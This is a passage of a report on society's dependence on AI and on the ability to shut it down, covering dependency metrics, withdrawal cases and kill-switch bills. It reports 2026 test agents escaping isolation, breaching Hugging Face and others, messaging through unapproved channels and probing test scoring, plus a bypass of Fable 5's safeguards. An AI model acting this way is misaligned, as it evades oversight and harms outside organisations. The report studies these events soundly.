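*Who's in Charge?*, which looks for disempowerment in chatbot conversations, also rates how dependent each user seems. Its four researchers, two of them at the AI company Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model grade reliance and dependency on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the user functions normally without AI. At the third, the user has difficulty functioning without it and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. At the highest, the user cannot function without it.

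Anthropic puts the highest level of dependence at about 1 in 2,500 conversations. In the researchers' illustration of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 40,000 would be at that level. One person could account for many of these conversations, so 40,000 is not a count of dependent people.

The scale relies on what people write, and no one tested how they coped without the AI. Someone who tells a chatbot that she can't get through the day without it might manage well, while a nurse who had forgotten how to do triage would have no reason to say so. The researchers also filtered out purely technical conversations before grading, including much of the coding help that a company might depend on. Their grader came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level is large on a four-level scale.

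Signs of disempowerment and of factors such as dependency seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The evidence comes from conversations that users chose to submit as feedback, so the trend may partly reflect a change in who submitted them. Regularly surveying the same users could settle this, particularly if some agreed to spend a week without the chatbot.

Records of AI incidents measure a different problem, overreliance, in which people trust AI without checking it adequately. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reported incidents for overreliance and found that cases rose as AI spread. These counts don't measure whether users could replace the AI. A hospital, for example, can check every output carefully and still have no substitute for the software.

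### What financial regulators look for

Banking regulators have long worried about firms that can't operate without an outside supplier. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, applies their methods to AI in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It recommends looking at whether a service is critical, how few suppliers provide it, and how easily a firm could replace it. A service is critical if its failure could seriously impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet important legal duties. A firm depends on a service in the strict sense if the service is critical and has no adequate replacement.

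The best figures come from British surveys of financial firms. Three suppliers accounted for 44% of the AI model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Outside companies implemented 33% of the AI uses, up from 17%. Supply was becoming more concentrated, but firms rated only about 16% of their AI uses as highly material to their business. These ratings may be too low, because a bank may not realise how important a system is until it fails.

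Regulators know least about replacements for AI services. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were assessing them in depth. As one possible measure, it suggests comparing the price and performance of widely used AI services, for instance with public rankings of models. This can show that a similar model exists, but not how long a bank would need to connect it to its systems, test it and retrain staff, which is the time T in the hospital formula.

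Having two suppliers may not help much either. The three largest cloud companies provide about three-quarters of the cloud services that British financial firms use, so two competing AI models could run in the same data centre. To detect this, a regulator would have to trace each service to the computers it runs on, but fewer than half of the authorities in the board's survey collected data on AI even once a year.

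### A set of indicators

The table lists these measures alongside others that would be more informative but that nobody collects regularly. The measures describe different parts of the problem, so combining them into a single score would be less informative than reporting them separately.

| Indicator | Present reading | Worrying direction | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback: share of critical functions that have run without AI in the past year | Not measured | Down | A short drill on a quiet day counts the same as a hard one |
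| Restoration time: hours until a minimum service runs without AI | Not measured | Up | One department may recover quickly by borrowing another's staff |
| Unaided staff: share who can do a task to a set standard without AI | A few studies, no regular measure | Down | Skilled staff may be too few to handle the work |
| Supplier concentration: share held by the three largest model providers | 44% of those named by British financial firms in 2024 | Up | Rival suppliers may share a model or cloud company |
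| Price of going without: extra pay that workers want for giving up AI | Not measured, but 30–50% of METR's developers held back some tasks | Up | People may dislike the work but still be able to do it |
| Legal exemptions: share of critical services that shutdown orders can't reach | Not measured | Up | A temporary exemption may allow time for a safe handover |
| AI running AI: share of an AI company's development and security work done without human review | No independent measure | Up | The company decides what counts as a task, and a few tasks may matter more than the rest |

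Legal exemptions from shutdown rules would show how disruptive legislators think withdrawing AI would be. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several laws that would require developers to be able to shut down their models. If a final version exempted hospitals, banks and power companies, legislators would in effect have decided that those services couldn't do without AI. The exemption might still be sensible, but it would be more worrying if it had no end date and didn't require anyone to prepare a fallback.

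The last indicator matters because an AI company may need its models to contain one of them. In *AI 2027*, the model under suspicion already handles much of the company's cybersecurity. Such a company would have to replace its defences before switching the model off. Public evidence gives only a rough idea of how much code AI writes. METR estimates that a single tool, Claude Code, writes about 4% of the changes that programmers save on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This estimate does not show whether the programmers could maintain their projects without the tool.

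Organisations can also lack a working off switch, which is a separate problem from dependence. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. A hospital could set up and test an off switch in a week and still be unable to cope without the AI once it was shut down.

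### A 48-hour exercise at the hospital

The most direct way to measure dependence is to switch the AI off for a while. Suppose a hospital plans to run its scheduling, triage and records without AI from noon on a Sunday until noon on Tuesday, which covers two nights and a busy Monday. It tells staff a month ahead and first rehearses on one ward with actors playing the patients. During the exercise, a senior doctor can restart the software at any time.

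The hospital has to decide whether to stop the software completely or leave it running but hide its results from staff. If the software kept running, a small safety team could step in if the nurses overlooked a patient the software had ranked as urgent. But the exercise would then miss unlisted connections, such as a pharmacy program that takes its data from the triage system. The hospital could start by hiding the results and switch the software off only in a later exercise, once the nurses had shown that they could triage safely.

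| What to record | What would signal trouble |
|---|---|
| Time from the order until all the AI has stopped | Something that nobody had listed keeps running, or fails |
| Time until nurses triage the first patient by hand | A critically ill patient could not have waited that long |
| Share of patients triaged within 15 minutes, hour by hour | The share falls on the second day |
| Urgent patients ranked too low | Senior nurses who review the records later find more such errors than in normal weeks |
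| Extra hours worked, and by whom | The hospital copes only because of a few people close to retirement |
| Operations and appointments moved to other days | Managers have to clear much of the schedule beforehand |
| Requests to end the exercise early, and the reasons | Senior staff won't continue past the first night |

The hourly figures matter more than the average. Suppose two hospitals each receive 300 patients at a steady rate during the exercise, and normally triage all of them on time. The first triages 50% on time in the first twelve hours, 70% in the next twelve and 80% on the second day. The second triages 90%, then 70%, then 60%. Both triage 210 patients on time, or 70%. The first hospital starts badly but improves, and clearer instructions might fix most of its problem. The second has a good plan for the first evening but is exhausting its staff.

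The share triaged on time gives a rough value for f, the part of the harm that staff can prevent. If replacing the software took 180 days and each hospital stayed at its second-day level, a shutdown with almost no notice would cause the equivalent of 36 days of full disruption at the first hospital and 72 at the second. A 48-hour exercise can't show whether either hospital would stay at that level, because staff might get better with practice or resign.

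It also can't detect a change in rare errors. If 1% of patients normally receive a dangerously low ranking, the hospital would expect three such errors among 300 patients, but chance would produce six or more about 8% of the time. If twenty hospitals pooled their results, they would expect 60 errors, and chance would almost never produce 120.

People may also avoid the test without meaning to cheat. Developers in METR's study held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. Hospital managers might postpone complicated operations until the test is over, and nurses might consult a chatbot on their own phones. The hospital should record both, because each shows where staff thought they couldn't manage without AI. It should also repeat the test every year with the same rules, and give less notice once it has become routine.

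Even a very good result would apply only to this hospital's own AI, because ambulance dispatchers, drug wholesalers and neighbouring hospitals would still be using theirs during the exercise. A region could test some of these links by having several organisations switch off their AI together, starting with less critical services, but no exercise could safely reproduce an AI shutdown across the whole economy.

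### Whether a warning would come in time

Barnett expects that governments may recognise a dangerous level of dependence only after they have passed it. There are good reasons to think so. Nobody has watched a country reach such a level, so nobody knows which measurements would warn of it. Annual surveys may also be too infrequent to give warning in time. Once a government rewards hospitals for good results in shutdown exercises, managers will prepare for them, perhaps by rostering their best triage nurses that week, and the results may then overstate how well the hospitals would normally cope.

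However, an indicator can be useful without predicting a point of no return. Officials deciding whether to order a shutdown need to estimate how much disruption it would cause now, and exercises measure part of that directly. If a hospital took four hours to restore a minimum service in last year's exercise and eleven in this year's, it has good reason to train more nurses, whether or not it is near any threshold. Repeated exercises could also show whether recovery is getting slower, which in some models happens as a tipping point approaches.

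Failing a shutdown exercise is stronger evidence than passing one. If a hospital fails an announced two-day exercise, with doctors ready to end it and every other organisation working normally, it would almost certainly fail in a sudden shutdown lasting a month. A hospital that passes might still fail in a real shutdown, which would be longer, less convenient and more widespread. Barnett's doubt therefore applies mainly to reassuring results, and a government would be relying on those results if it waited for an indicator to turn red before preparing.

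If a hospital refuses to try working without its AI triage software because patients might die, the refusal is itself a warning sign of dependence. The sign could be misleading, since the managers may be overcautious or unwilling to pay for the extra staff. A rehearsal with actors would help to show whether the hospital really depends on the software, at no risk to patients. If the nurses couldn't triage the actors without it, the hospital would know that it was dependent and roughly how much training it needed.

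Willingness to shut down AI is harder to test in advance than the ability to manage without it. Everyone in a shutdown exercise knows when the AI will be back, so a minister who approves one gives up very little. The same minister might refuse to order a shutdown with no end date, even if every hospital in the country had passed the exercise.

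## What happened when AI services were withdrawn or failed

When a regulator or a company withdraws an AI product, its users may not know whether it will return, and they have to wait, find a substitute, get round the ban or protest. The best-documented cases are Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI's two attempts to retire its GPT-4o model, and the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Italy's block is the most informative about lost work, because neighbouring countries kept their access and economists could compare them with Italy.

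### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, which began the next day. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI restored access in late April after responding to these concerns. ChatGPT was four months old when the block began, so probably few people had reorganised their jobs around it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working during the block.

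The largest reported effect comes from a draft that its authors later replaced. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block. "Output" here meant publishing a release, a version of a program ready for others to download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a typical day, and the block lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity didn't measurably change, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect. The difference had gone by the third working day, so a team that postponed a release until then would have lost very little.

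Many Italians looked for a way round the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on Google's normalised scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the expected level. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use, so they could not tell how many of the people who searched got back in.

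Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more than 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the block with the first four after it. It found no significant overall change in output, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4% in the chance that a developer produced something on a given day. The clearest loss was in routine work, where the chance that a developer closed a reported problem fell by about a third, from a low starting point.

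Less experienced developers did more without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting these developers' time, citing a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted the developers. The gain shrank within days, and a result that depends on the error rate of a 2023 chatbot probably doesn't apply to current models.

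Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reach a different answer by looking at a longer period. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, as measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. Novices lost the most, whereas in the four-day study they had gained.

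Both results could be right. Software projects take weeks, so developers could have spent the first few days finishing work they had already started, and slowed down only when they reached something unfamiliar. The two studies also use different measures and comparison countries. Four weeks is the more useful period for judging dependence, and a loss of 6.4% is small. However, that average includes developers who had never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of developers had been using it, the loss for those users would have been about 26%. Switching to VPNs or rival chatbots would also make the measured loss smaller than the true one, but Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it was unlikely to have changed their results much.

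The block also reduced "skill acquisition" by 8.4%. This measure counts how often developers began using new programming languages, so it mixes learning with a kind of reliance. Someone who could write in a language only with ChatGPT's help would count as having learned it, and would stop using it when ChatGPT disappeared. The result therefore need not contradict the Turkish school experiment, in which students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam.

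Financial analysts were less successful at getting round the block, or less interested in trying. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used detection software and found less AI-written text in Italian analysts' work during the block. Those analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An earlier version of the paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, especially for companies that few analysts followed. That gap tends to widen when traders are less sure what a share is worth.

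According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the block. This is much larger than the loss in developers' output, but it reflects investors' expectations. In April 2023 investors couldn't know that the block would last four weeks, and they may have been pricing in years without the technology, or stricter regulation of other kinds.

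### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning users. GPT-4o was an older model with a warm and often flattering manner. Many of its users were furious, even though they could use GPT-5 immediately at no extra cost. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and gave the model back to paying subscribers.

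OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The argument over what happened is about how much these work needs mattered compared with taste or affection.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new model was less capable. Users had described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold and soulless. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English just after the switch. One Japanese user compared the old model to a close friend and wrote, "I cried all morning."

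Counts of the protest posts give a more mixed picture. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found attachment of this kind in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Some people complained about disrupted work, including one who called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their own tools. Only 93 posts combined attachment with practical dependence.

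*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts. About 15% covered experiences with the model, 11% organising the protest, and 10% users' rights and AI governance. People also discussed notice periods and whether the replacement was ready. The posts don't show how the average user felt, because people who adapted easily had no reason to post. They do suggest that even the protesters wanted several things, and that a longer notice period would have met some of their demands.

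Nobody seems to have measured whether these users got less done with GPT-5. Some complained that it was worse at reasoning or less creative. They may have been right about their own tasks, since a user who has spent months adjusting instructions to one model has to start again with another. But this difficulty came from switching between two working products, and a writer who preferred GPT-4o could still get a draft from GPT-5 the same day.

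OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time the company didn't give in. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. But OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so the share among people who could choose it was higher. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. OpenAI kept the model available to software developers through its programming interface, according to its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

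Much had changed besides the 15 days' notice, so the notice may not have made the difference. OpenAI had released two improved versions of GPT-5, and most users had spent six months getting used to the new models while the old one was still available. The reversal in August had in effect turned an abrupt withdrawal into a six-month phase-out. Users who found it easy to leave the old model had presumably done so during those months. Those who remained were more attached on average, but too few to worry a company of OpenAI's size.

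*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model intending it, just as companion apps can send messages meant to delay a goodbye without having any intentions of their own. If someone had found a serious danger in GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep it switched off against the wishes of some of its best customers. It might well have done so, because a serious danger would have been a much better reason to give them than the launch of a new product.

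### Fable 5, withdrawn after three days

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide less than five hours after receiving a US government order. It had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, it received a directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The directive took effect at once and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 9:59 pm, requests to the two models returned an error that pointed users to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, aicentral reported in *Grounded*.

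The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government never published a detailed case of its own.

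If Anthropic is right, officials withdrew a model on thin evidence. But almost nobody depended on Fable 5 yet, so withdrawing it caused little disruption, and even a small chance of serious harm could justify the order. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who could use it. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a commentary by a business consultancy, points out that most companies hadn't had time to build the model into their products, and considers a substantial effect on them unlikely. The case fits Collingridge's account, because the government acted when withdrawal was easiest and when it knew least about the model.

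On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, more than 18 days after it was withdrawn. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with the company on the model's "alignment" with American interests. Neither account gives customer complaints as a reason for the decision.

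The model returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The filter blocked it more than 99% of the time, but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. A group called BridgeMind claimed that the model's score on its debugging test had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had verified this. Customers had an older model to use while they waited for the fix, which made the returned model somewhat less useful.

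Later spending suggests that most businesses could manage without Fable 5. *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, cites findings from Ramp, a payments company that sees the transactions of 70,000 American firms. The model's share of those firms' spending on Anthropic's tools levelled off at 11%. Firms kept it for their hardest problems and gave routine work to cheaper models, which the article attributes to price. The suspension may also have made some firms wary, but these figures can't separate that effect from the effect of price.

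### A phase-out and an outage

In February 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use of AI, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on them six months to do so. Rival models were already on the market, so the six-month period suggests that officials expected the delay to come from connecting, testing and approving a replacement. That was only their expectation, and agencies might have needed much less time or much more.

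An outage resembles a withdrawal without notice, except that everyone involved wants the service restored. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, apps and websites in many countries. Amazon repaired the database service where the fault began in about three hours, but other services that relied on it did not fully recover until the afternoon, roughly 15 hours after the fault began. Restarting AI after an emergency shutdown could also be slow, because the services that rely on it would need time to recover. If an official stops a hospital's triage system for an hour and then finds that the alarm was false, the hospital may lose much more than an hour of service.

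The outage also took down competitors together if they rented computers in the same place, as a hospital's two AI suppliers might.

### Notice, substitutes and attachment

| Withdrawal | Notice | What people could still use | What they lost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | One day | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a workaround | About 6% of developers' output over four weeks, in the longer study | OpenAI answered the regulator's concerns within a month |
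| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | A familiar manner and carefully adjusted ways of working | OpenAI restored it to subscribers within 24 hours |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Improved versions of GPT-5 | Much the same, for far fewer people | OpenAI kept to its decision |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models | Probably little, since few firms had built on it | The government lifted its order after 18 days |

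The length of notice explains little about how well people coped. Three of the four withdrawals came with a day's warning or less, and people coped each time because a substitute was already running. Notice would have mattered more if they had needed to hire people or wait for a new system.

Users' objections forced a reversal only in August 2025, when OpenAI brought back a model within a day even though it was offering a newer one in its place. Fable 5, the most capable model Anthropic had ever released to the public, stayed off for more than 18 days. Whether a product was restored therefore depended more on who was deciding than on how much function people had lost. OpenAI could lose subscribers by ignoring them, whereas the Commerce Department had no customers. If that pattern holds, companies will find it harder than governments to withdraw a product that people love, but it will become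 harder for governments too once those people are a large share of the voters.

These cases are poor evidence about removing AI in general, because nearly all of them removed one product while its competitors kept running. When another model can take over the same afternoon, T in the hospital formula is close to zero, and so is the disruption, whatever the value of f, the share of the harm that trained staff can prevent by themselves. These cases therefore don't show how large f is. Italy's developers came closest to a test, but they had all been working without ChatGPT five months earlier. A hospital that had closed its triage training ten years before would be in a different position, and none of the withdrawals involved an organisation like that.

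In 2026, while Fable 5 was suspended, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Customers of both companies could keep using earlier models, which were nearly as good. An order that also covered those models would have forced customers to rely on their own staff and older software, and would have provided the first real measurement of f.

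## How developers and governments responded to the incidents of 2026

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggests that people may not manage to respond to dangerous AI "until we have a clear warning shot". He expects people to understand in general that automated systems can fail badly, but he expects nobody to know how big the risk to society is, and reducing it could be expensive. Fixing small failures well could make matters worse, because there might then be no medium-sized failure to alarm people before a very large one.

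In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The companies paused some of their training and testing, and politicians proposed laws that would let officials shut AI systems down. The pauses don't seem to have affected products that customers were already using. The year's events are therefore much better evidence about whether a warning can interrupt AI development than about whether a warning can stop AI that people rely on.

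### Agents that left their tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. They reached a database that held solutions to the test. METR, which investigated the breach, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

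The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, it did not know it had a reason to shut them down.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,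 Anthropic releases* lists governments and banks among the targets.

### Disagreement about what the warning meant

Christiano specified a clear warning, and people disagreed about how clear a warning the breach was. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, cited it as evidence that powerful AI systems can "go rogue". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). If Thierer is right, the breach shows a need for better security around tests but provides little evidence about AI with aims of its own.

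OpenAI's account supports him in part, because the test instructed the models to look for advanced ways of breaking into systems. But OpenAI also said that the models did this outside the test's intended scope, and they exchanged messages through a channel nobody had approved. That is a failure of control, even if none of them was seeking power.

The incidents happened in the AI companies' own laboratories. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). But that month President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China.

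Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter warning that there was limited time to strengthen cyber defences. If AI makes attacks faster, defenders probably need AI to keep up. A hospital that installed an AI system to guard its network would then have another system it couldn't safely switch off, and it might need that system most when the danger was greatest. A warning shot can therefore increase dependence on AI, much as drone attacks lead to automated city defences in Christiano's 2021 story.

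### What the companies stopped

Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.

| Announced or reported | What the company stopped | For how long | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Models already released |
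| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Models already released, and GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| 31 August | Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations, and reinforcement learning in its riskier environments | Several weeks for the training | Models already released, and Claude Fable 5.1 from the next day |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident of additional safeguards | Models already released, as the press understood the announcement |
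| 28 September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Earlier models |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Axios, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The September entries come from the Associated Press, the Press Trust of India and Reuters. OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra by 7 August because it did not meet stricter security controls.

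These pauses interrupted the companies' own work, but customers were still getting more capable models to rely on. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, although it had rated the model's cyber risk "Critical". It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. The companies evidently believed they could make a product safe enough to sell while they were still repairing how they trained and tested its successors.

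OpenAI's announcement in late September is harder to interpret. The company said it would pause "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Tool use means that a model can operate other software, for instance to browse the web or run a program. The context suggests that OpenAI meant models it was still developing, and press reports treated the announcement as a pause in training. Read literally, however, the phrase could include work that released models were doing for paying customers.

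Restricting a model's tool use makes it less dangerous without switching it off. If the hospital's supplier did this, nurses could still type in symptoms and get a triage priority, but the scheduling agent could no longer change bookings, so clerks would have to enter them by hand. The restriction might be enough if the danger came only from what the model could do to other systems.

Both companies could keep selling their products without arguing that customers depended on them. The breaches had happened during tests, some of which encouraged hacking, so the obvious remedy was to stop the tests. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to a test of dependence, because it was a released model that took part in the Hugging Face breach. None of the pauses in the table withdrew it from service. But users such as hospital clerks don't ask it to break into anything, so OpenAI could have had good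 reason to keep it available even if nobody depended on it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Because of those results, OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a new product. The decision took nothing away from customers, since no business had yet built anything on the model.

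The events of 2026 offer little support for the worry that good repairs would leave people without warnings. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The company had fixed enough to resume work but had not prevented another failure. Christiano's claim might still hold for more mature safety practices, but it is hard to test because incidents that developers prevent leave no public record.

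### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the best-developed American proposal on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had said anything publicly. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill. The breach may still have won the bill more attention.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offering them had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

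The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no such harm, such as a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The government could therefore use this power at an early sign of lost control, but not against a model that had done nothing yet, even if tests suggested it was about to cause a disaster.

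The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would also have had a reasonable case that the exclusion applied.

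If the Secretary ordered the hospital's supplier to stop its model, the supplier would have to preserve the weights, tell its customers about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that the model had stopped. The bill does not guarantee notice before the shutdown. The supplier would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, but the model would stay off throughout.

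If the Secretary reversed the order at the end of those seven days, a hospital with no fallback would have suffered seven days of full disruption. Trained staff who could prevent 80% of the harm would reduce that to the equivalent of 1.4 days. A second supplier that needed ten days to take over, as in the earlier example, would not help. Training staff is therefore more useful than a slow standby contract when an emergency order turns out to be mistaken or brief. The bill gives only the AI company the right to appeal, although the hospital and its patients might suffer most from the order.

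The fines would also be harder on small companies than on large ones. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about fifteen times the daily income of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only a fifth of the daily income of one that earns $36.5 billion. The bill also lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

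The bill partly accounts for dependence on AI. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a graduated response. That response could include slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary would not have to act on either consideration. The emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but there is no separate test of how much disruption the order would cause.

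The bill's only exemption is for companies that offer the technology solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Hospitals, banks and power companies are not exempt. The sponsors seem to think critical services could withstand a shutdown if officials managed it carefully, but they would leave a later regulator to work out how.

### Other proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown mechanism in advanced models sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. Its sponsor, the Republican senator John Kennedy, asked the Senate on 16 September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Tom Kean Jr introduced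 a House bill with the same name eight days later.

Companies are well placed to make shutdown decisions because they know their systems best and can act within minutes. But they have more to lose than officials do from angering customers. OpenAI, for example, quickly reversed its removal of GPT-4o after users complained.

California's plan would let the state act when companies refuse to. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study on 18 September, and his administration published the recommendations in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a power to halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control. An order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Unlike Lieu and Moran's bill, the plan would let the government act before anything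 had happened.

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who decides | Provision for continuity of service | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
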